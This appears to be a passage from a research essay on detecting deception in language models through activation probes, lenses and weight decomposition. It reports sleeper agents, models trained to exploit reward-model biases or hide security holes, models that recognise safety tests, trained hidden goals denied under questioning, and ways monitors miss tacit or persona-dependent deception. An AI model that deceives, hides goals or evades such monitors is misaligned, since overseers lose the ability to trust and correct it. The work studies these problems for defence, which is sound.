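In a model trained to write malicious code, the lens produced the words "secretly" and "trick". In another model, trained to exploit the biases of the models that score answers during training, it produced "reward" and "bias". These words are the most direct signs so far that a trained disposition to mislead can come with an activation state about misleading.

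These results are still open to other interpretations. The lens also registers when a model notices a bug in code it is reading. A model that writes a hidden security hole might likewise represent the trick as a fact about the code and not as its own aim. Running the lens on an honest model while it reads the same malicious code would be a useful comparison. If "secretly" and "trick" came up there too, they wouldn't distinguish an author's intention from a reader's judgement.

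Gurnee and colleagues have evidence that models use the states their lens picks out. In some safety tests, words such as "fake" and "fictional" appeared in the lens, which suggested that the model recognised the test. Ablating the corresponding directions could bring out hidden malicious behaviour. In another experiment, they trained a model to state ethical principles when interrupted and asked to reflect. Its behaviour also improved when nobody interrupted, and words such as "honest" and "integrity" appeared in the lens. Ablating those directions undid most of the improvement. In this case, a disposition to state ethical principles had produced activation states that the model used even when it didn't state them.

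When Gurnee and colleagues suppressed all states of this kind, the model still wrote fluently and made many automatic inferences, but it did poorly on more complex reasoning. A one-word denial might therefore not depend on these states, but working out how a contrary buyer will react probably would. The lens can also miss content that takes several tokens to express, and most of what a model represents lies outside the states the lens reads.

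In the experiments below, the researchers who intervened on activations did not vary what the target believed. Shkolnikov's test with Amy did, but the results described earlier concern which answers the model preferred. An experiment could combine the two approaches by steering a model along a deception direction, once when Amy knows about the tip and once when she doesn't.

| Experiment | What the researchers could read | Evidence that the model used it | Did they vary the target's beliefs? |
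|---|---|---|---|
| Standard probe on ten data sets (Natarajan and colleagues) | Deceptive replies, with AUROCs from 0.374 to 0.984 | None | No |
| Gemma 3 under instructions to lie (Kumar) | The deceptive condition, whether or not the model lied | None | No |
| Llama 3.1 70B with an instruction or an incentive (Luikham) | Deception during the reply, but barely before it when there was no instruction | Steering produced and suppressed deceptive replies | No |
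| Allies and rivals (Jayabahu) | The flag's true value | None, since the study concerned only what probes can read | No, only the speaker's stated role |
| Sleeper agents (Anthropic) | Whether a prompt would set off the bad behaviour | None | No |
| Loan model (Farquhar and colleagues) | Nationality, from its effect on the summaries and decisions | Changing the nationality in the application changed the decisions | No, but one training run reversed the monitor's score |
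| Unlearning (Arditi and Chughtai) | Meaningless activity on dangerous topics | Removing it recovered much of the knowledge | Not applicable |
| Self-description (Betley and colleagues) | The model's own statements about its habits | None | No |
| Jacobian lens (Gurnee and colleagues) | "Secretly" and "trick" in a model that writes malicious code | Ablation changed behaviour in the experiments on safety tests and ethical principles | No |

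## What probes can and cannot detect

Four versions of the trading model could all deny the tip in the same words but arrive at the denial in different ways. Depending on the version, a linear probe might flag the denial reliably, only in familiar situations, or not at all.

### Four ways to produce the same denial

Detection is easiest if the model represents its aim of making the boss believe there was no tip as a single direction in its activations. A linear probe can learn that direction if its training examples evoke the aim and don't merely share an instruction to lie. The probe should also work when the model hides a data leak from an auditor, if the model represents the aim to deceive in the same way in both cases.

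A network may represent a deceptive aim explicitly even when one kind of probe finds nothing. For example, later layers might treat the aim as present when exactly one of two activations is on, a pattern that no linear rule can extract, or the aim might appear only at a layer the probe doesn't read. In *Telling FIBS*, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) compared several kinds of probe on AI agents that were secretly carrying out a second task. On Kimi K3, a very large open model, an average of linear probes had an AUROC of 0.89 at picking out the steps that served the secret task. A small transformer that read six layers and every token of the last exchange reached 0.98. On the other large models, the difference between kinds of probe was at most 0.05.

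A model can also mislead the boss without representing the aim of misleading them, by responding to facts it does represent, as the car seller does. Suppose it represents that its answer is false (*f* = 1) and that the boss can't check it (*u* = 1), and its weights turn this combination into a denial. A probe could learn to flag a reply whenever *f* + *u* is greater than 1.5. This rule classifies all the training examples below correctly, but it fails when the model misleads people by other means or says false things for other reasons.

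| Reply | Like the training examples? | *f* | *u* | Does the probe flag it? | Is it misleading? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Denies the tip to a boss who can't check | Yes | 1 | 1 | Yes | Yes |
| Jokes that it has bought the stock exchange | Yes | 1 | 0 | No | No |
| Reports a true price that the boss can't check | Yes | 0 | 1 | No | No |
| Says "Nobody at the company told me" when an outside lawyer did | No | 0 | 1 | No | Yes |
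| Denies the tip to a boss who could check but never does | No | 1 | 0 | No | Yes |
| Invents a spy's past for the boss's novel | No | 1 | 1 | Yes | No |

A probe that detected an explicit aim to mislead could get all six right. This model has no explicit aim to mislead, so researchers would have to notice each new way it misleads people and train the probe on it.

Tacit deception is hardest to detect when the model represents neither a deceptive intention nor any distinctive components of one. Smith and colleagues illustrate this with a model that is only a table of stored answers, some of which an observer would call strategic deception. Nothing in the table marks those answers as lies, so a classifier trained on some of them couldn't predict the others. No real system could store enough answers for open-ended conversation, but a network might work almost like such a table on a narrow topic.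 For example, it might output that a faulty heater is safe because training rewarded that sentence, without retrieving any information about the fault. Its activations could then look like those behind any other statement that training had strongly reinforced.

A network that lies to some people and tells others the truth can't be completely opaque to probes, because its activations must differ between the two groups. But the difference may seem unrelated to deception. If the network lies only to customers who mention a discount code, a probe might detect only the mention of the code.

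### What has to recur

A detector can only work on new cases if something recurs when the model deceives. Smith and colleagues compare this with interrogating people, which works, to the extent that it does, because liars tend to be stressed. People can lie without being stressed, so the interrogator is relying on a by-product of lying. A probe could likewise detect tacit deception through a by-product, as long as that by-product recurred across cases.

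Deception would be easiest for a probe to detect if the model had a "deception" feature that was active whenever it deceived. This feature might help cause the deception or only accompany it. A feature that only accompanies deception might, for example, register that a statement is false regardless of who made it. For now, written reasoning also tends to accompany complicated deception because, as Smith and colleagues note, models struggle to carry out complicated deceptive plans without it.

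They give the example of a chess program that often makes the same kind of attack but, like AlphaZero, finds each move through a separate search, so the attacks have no common internal cause. They suggest that a model reasoning in its activations rather than in words might have something in common with such a program. They also expect simpler, reflex-like kinds of deception to have separate mechanisms, so a probe that caught every strategic lie might still miss reflex-like deception.

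### What an alarm and a silence are worth

Some invented figures show how much tacit deception could matter to someone who relies on a probe. Suppose that the probe flags 95 per cent of deceptive replies with an explicit intention, but only 5 per cent of those with a tacit one. If 40 per cent of deceptive replies are tacit, its overall recall is

0.6 × 0.95 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.59.

Suppose also that one reply in ten is deceptive and that the probe wrongly flags 1 per cent of honest replies. Out of 1,000 replies, we would expect:

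| | 40% of deceptive replies are tacit | All deceptive replies are explicit |
|---|---|---|
| Deceptive and flagged | 59 | 95 |
| Deceptive and not flagged | 41 | 5 |
| Honest and flagged | 9 | 9 |
| Honest and not flagged | 891 | 891 |
| Chance that a flagged reply is deceptive | 87% | 91% |
| Chance that an unflagged reply is deceptive | 4.4% | 0.6% |

The tacit cases barely change the chance that a flagged reply is deceptive, but they make an unflagged reply about eight times as likely to be deceptive. Of the 41 deceptive replies that the probe misses, 38 are tacit. If every deceptive reply were tacit, the absence of a flag would lower the chance of deception only from 10 per cent to 9.6 per cent.

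Checking more replies doesn't solve this. Suppose one model in ten deceives in every reply, and 40 per cent of those models are tacit deceivers. If the probe's errors on different replies are independent, a model with ten unflagged replies still has a 2.9 per cent chance of being a deceiver. If all the deceivers were explicit, the chance would be practically zero.

An alarm is good evidence of deception only if researchers have measured the false-positive rate on honest replies like those the probe will be used on. If that rate were 10 per cent, because users often asked for fiction, only about 40 per cent of the alarms in the first column would be correct. Honest replies are fairly easy to collect, so researchers can measure this rate. But to learn how strongly the absence of an alarm indicates honesty, they need examples of the deception that the probe might miss.

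The 95 per cent figure may be too high. In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) at the UK's AI Security Institute repeated the original test of the standard deception probe and found that the released code set the threshold incorrectly. Correcting the mistake reduced recall at a 1 per cent false-positive rate from at least 96 per cent to 73.2 per cent.

Cooney and colleagues distinguish a weak and a strong hope for lie detectors. On the weak hope, a detector is one of several auditing tools and can be useful even if it only detects something that often accompanies lying. On the strong hope, it supports claims such as "this model does not believe it has goal G" with at least 95 per cent confidence. The strong hope depends on how strongly a detector's failure to fire indicates that the model is not lying, and they consider this hope far out of reach for current methods.

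### The labelling problem

To replace the invented recall figures with measured ones, researchers would need replies they know to be strategically deceptive. Smith and colleagues argue that nobody has enough such replies. A false reply may be a reflex or part of a role. It may also be sincere, because a prompt can change what a model believes.

Researchers told Gemini that it was Qwen, a rival model. They then found it very hard to get Gemini to give up the new identity, so it may not have been lying when it called itself Qwen. When the prompt instead said "Pretend you are Qwen", Gemini readily went back to being Gemini once they told it to stop role-playing. A benchmark that compared Gemini's answers with its usual identity would count its claim to be Qwen as a lie in both cases.

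Labels can also miss deception. In one MASK scenario, a church has rodents and a visitor asks whether the staff know. The model admitted that they did, but falsely assured the visitor that the rodents were only in areas away from the sanctuary and that a pest-control company was dealing with them. MASK labelled the reply honest because it checked only whether the model lied about what the staff knew.

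Researchers can take labels from the chain of thought. Smith and colleagues agree that a label is usually clear when a model writes down its intention to deceive, but this method counts all unwritten deception as honest. It also selects for intentions that the model has put into words, which are explicit by any standard, so a probe's recall on them is weak evidence of its recall on tacit ones.

Researchers can also train models to lie, or train a belief into a model and then have it deny that belief. Smith and colleagues had hoped this would settle which statements to label as lies, but training might only teach a model to say certain words. Cooney and colleagues examined seven families of such models and found limited evidence that most of them held the beliefs they were supposed to be lying about.

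They responded by training thirteen models of their own, each of which wrote its hidden belief in its chain of thought but denied it in its answers. One type secretly believed the user was female. To test whether it held this belief, they asked it, among other things, to translate "I was very pleased" into French, where the adjective shows the speaker's gender. The best version acted on its belief about the user's gender in 78 per cent of such tests, which is decent evidence that it had learned more than to repeat a set phrase.

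On these models, the standard probe had a median balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on lies and on honest replies) of 0.52, barely better than guessing. It had scored 0.85 on lies induced by prompts. A probe trained on answers to the question "did you lie?" fell from 0.81 to 0.65. Both probes had AUROCs of about 0.75, so part of the problem was where their thresholds were set. A language model that read the chain of thought did best, at 0.82, but Cooney and colleagues had kept only replies whose written reasoning showed the tested model's belief.

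The researchers acknowledge that their method is circular. To show that a model believes the opposite of what it says, they must already have some way of detecting the lie. They can therefore build tests only from lies that are already detectable in some way, so the tests leave out beliefs that show no detectable sign.

Smith and colleagues also consider studying deception that arises without anyone setting it up, particularly in agents, whose actions can contradict their words. But in realistic settings, any given action has many more possible explanations, and current models may not deceive strategically in such settings at all. Another option is to train a detector on simple lies and hope it also catches strategic ones. They think this might work, but nobody could check without examples of strategic lies.

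Smith and colleagues' most promising suggestion may be to test detectors in games where lying helps a player win. Two equally good players should each win half the time. If one starts winning more often when given a lie detector, the detector must be providing useful information, and nobody needs to label any lies to show this. But the detector might have learned only the game. In Werewolf, where a few players are secretly werewolves, it could succeed by identifying the werewolves rather than their lies. The researchers therefore suggest testing it on related games as well.

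### Probing for known falsehoods

If intentions are too hard to label, researchers could instead look for statements that the model believes to be false. Smith and colleagues think that such statements are easier to produce, and that researchers could use a detector for them when questioning a model about what it has done. They add that the labels would still depend on the model's beliefs, so role-play and changed beliefs would still make labeling difficult.

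Hollinsworth and colleagues trained a probe on about 163,000 conversations. In most of the false examples, the model contradicts something earlier in the text. For instance, a model gives a wrong answer, the user asks "Did you answer accurately?" and the model replies "Yes". To monitor an agent, they insert a question after each of its actions, such as "Did you do anything the user did not ask you to do?", and compare the probe's scores for the answers "Yes" and "No". If the agent represents that it has done something extra, "No" is a known falsehood, whether or not the agent aims to deceive the user.

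At a false positive rate of 1 per cent, the best probe on one large model flagged at least 25 percentage points more of the harmful steps than a text monitor, a language model that read the agents' actions. The comparison somewhat favours the probe, because the agents got their secret task from an instruction that the text monitor couldn't see but that influenced the activations the probe read. An agent whose secret goal came from training would have no such instruction.

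The probes also did well at detecting lies about some goals that models had acquired in training. In one test, two models both denied having a particular goal, but only one of them had it. The probe flagged 94 per cent of the lies and 3 per cent of the honest denials, although they could not be told apart by their wording. Across eight trained models, most of them from Cooney and colleagues, the probes' median AUROC was 0.908. But comparing how likely each model was to answer "yes" or "no" when asked whether it had told the truth gave 0.913, so these lies may not have been very well hidden.

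A probe's failure to flag a denial can be misleading, as it was with another of the eight models. Hollinsworth and colleagues trained this model to steer business customers who asked about renting computer chips towards a fictional company, Bird Labs, and to deny having this goal. The probe flagged 94 per cent of its denials to business customers, with 2 per cent false positives. When the prompt said that the customer was on the free plan, the model behaved normally but still denied having the goal, and the probe flagged only 2 per cent of these denials.

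Hollinsworth and colleagues suggest that the character the model adopts for free customers "believes" it has no hidden goal. If so, the probe correctly left the character's denials unflagged. But the disposition to steer business customers was still in the weights, so an auditor who tested only the free plan would have missed it.

Probing for falsehood can detect tacit deception if the model represents that what it says is false, but not if the model misleads people with true statements or says whatever sounds good without keeping track of the truth.

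### Comparing a model with its earlier self

If a model always has the same aim, there are no examples without that aim to train a probe on. A version of the model from before the relevant training might provide them. Researchers could run the same text through both versions and subtract one set of activations from the other. Anthropic's comparison of a sleeper agent with the original Claude 2 relied on the same idea.

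The subtraction also captures everything else that training changed. Researchers could instead compare the model with a copy trained in the same way but without whatever taught the model to mislead people, if they knew what that was. The earlier version might also have already learned a disposition to mislead, since language models learn from human writing and people often lie.

Training a separate probe for each version of a network can distort the comparison, as it did with Jayabahu's fourteen prompts. Using the same probe throughout avoids this, but that probe might fail on a later version only because the network now represents the same content along a different direction. Further training of the network can also make an activation monitor less accurate, so developers need to retest the monitor on each new version.

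If the disposition is tacit, the two versions must have different weights, but their activations may hardly differ until the later version gives its misleading answer.

### Analysing the weights

*Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* (2025) explains that if training encodes mechanisms in a network's weights, it is natural to look for them there directly. This is difficult because the weights are not already divided into mechanisms.

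Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025), in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, proposed a way to divide them. They approximate each matrix of weights *W* as a sum of simple parts,

*W* ≈ Σ *u*ᵢ*v*ᵢᵀ.

Each part responds to one input direction, *v*ᵢ, and contributes along one output direction, *u*ᵢ. For example, a matrix that doubles the first number and triples the second splits into a doubling part and a tripling part. If the input is (4, 0), the output is (8, 0) with or without the tripling part, so that part is unnecessary for this input.

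The method looks for parts that add up to the original weights, with as few as possible needed for any one input. For each part and input, it predicts a number *g* between 0 and 1 for how much the network needs that part for that input. It then multiplies the part by a random number between *g* and 1. If *g* is 0, this may leave the part alone, weaken it or remove it almost completely, and the network's output should stay about the same in every case. The search favors low values of *g*, so a part should keep a high one only if the network uses it for that input.

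In 2025 the method recovered known mechanisms in toy networks. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, made the test harder by searching for the removals that would do the most damage, and applied the method to a small language model. They traced how the model's parts worked together to close brackets and choose between words like "his" and "her". They also manually edited some of the weights involved in predicting emotions and got the results they expected.

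This approach suits tacit dispositions because it doesn't require any state to represent the aim. If the same part were needed whenever the trading model misled someone, and removing it made the model honest, that part would be a good candidate for the common causal factor that Davies requires. But the language model in the 2026 study has only 67 million parameters, less than a hundredth as many as Gemma 2 9B. Researchers would also have to find inputs on which the model misleads people, since the method identifies parts by the inputs that need them. If a part were needed for every input, as a permanent aim might be, there would again be no contrasting inputs to identify it by.

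Even after the weights are divided into parts, someone would still have to work out what each part does. A part that reassures customers can look much like one that misleads them until a customer has something to worry about. The method also assumes that a network doesn't use all of its mechanisms on every input. If an intention arose from the network as a whole, dividing the weights might not reveal it.

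### Changing what the target believes

The changed-belief test, which Shkolnikov ran with Amy, doesn't depend on how a model represents its aim, so it is the best available check on deception that a probe might miss. However, a model that only follows a rule about what people know could also pass the test.

The test is slow because someone has to rerun the conversation with a different boss and compare the answers, so it suits spot checks better than monitoring every reply. Smith and colleagues also note that language models easily treat a description of a situation as an instruction to play along. If the denial disappears, the model's representation of the boss may have changed, or the model may be playing along with a story that now calls for honesty.

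Researchers could use the same change to test what a probe detects, by inserting an identical false "no" into two conversations, one in which the boss knows about the tip and one in which he doesn't. A probe for falsehood should give both about the same score, while a probe for an intention to mislead should score the reply lower when the boss already knows. If neither score is high, this might be because the model didn't choose the inserted answer and has no intention behind it.

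### Probes in use

Developers already run probes on models the public uses, but the best-documented examples, including Google's probes for Gemini, are designed to detect misuse. Hollinsworth and colleagues also cite Constitutional Classifiers++, a 2026 system that uses activations to stop users from tricking a model into ignoring its safety rules. Misuse is much easier to label than deception, because people can usually tell from the conversation whether a user asked for something dangerous.

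Hollinsworth and colleagues report that the leading monitors for misbehaviour by the models themselves still read text, including the agent's actions and sometimes its chain of thought. They recommend adding probes wherever a model could be dangerous, since probes cost far less to run. They are more cautious about using probes to clear a model before release. If a model misbehaves only when it adopts a particular character, a probe may detect nothing while that character is inactive.
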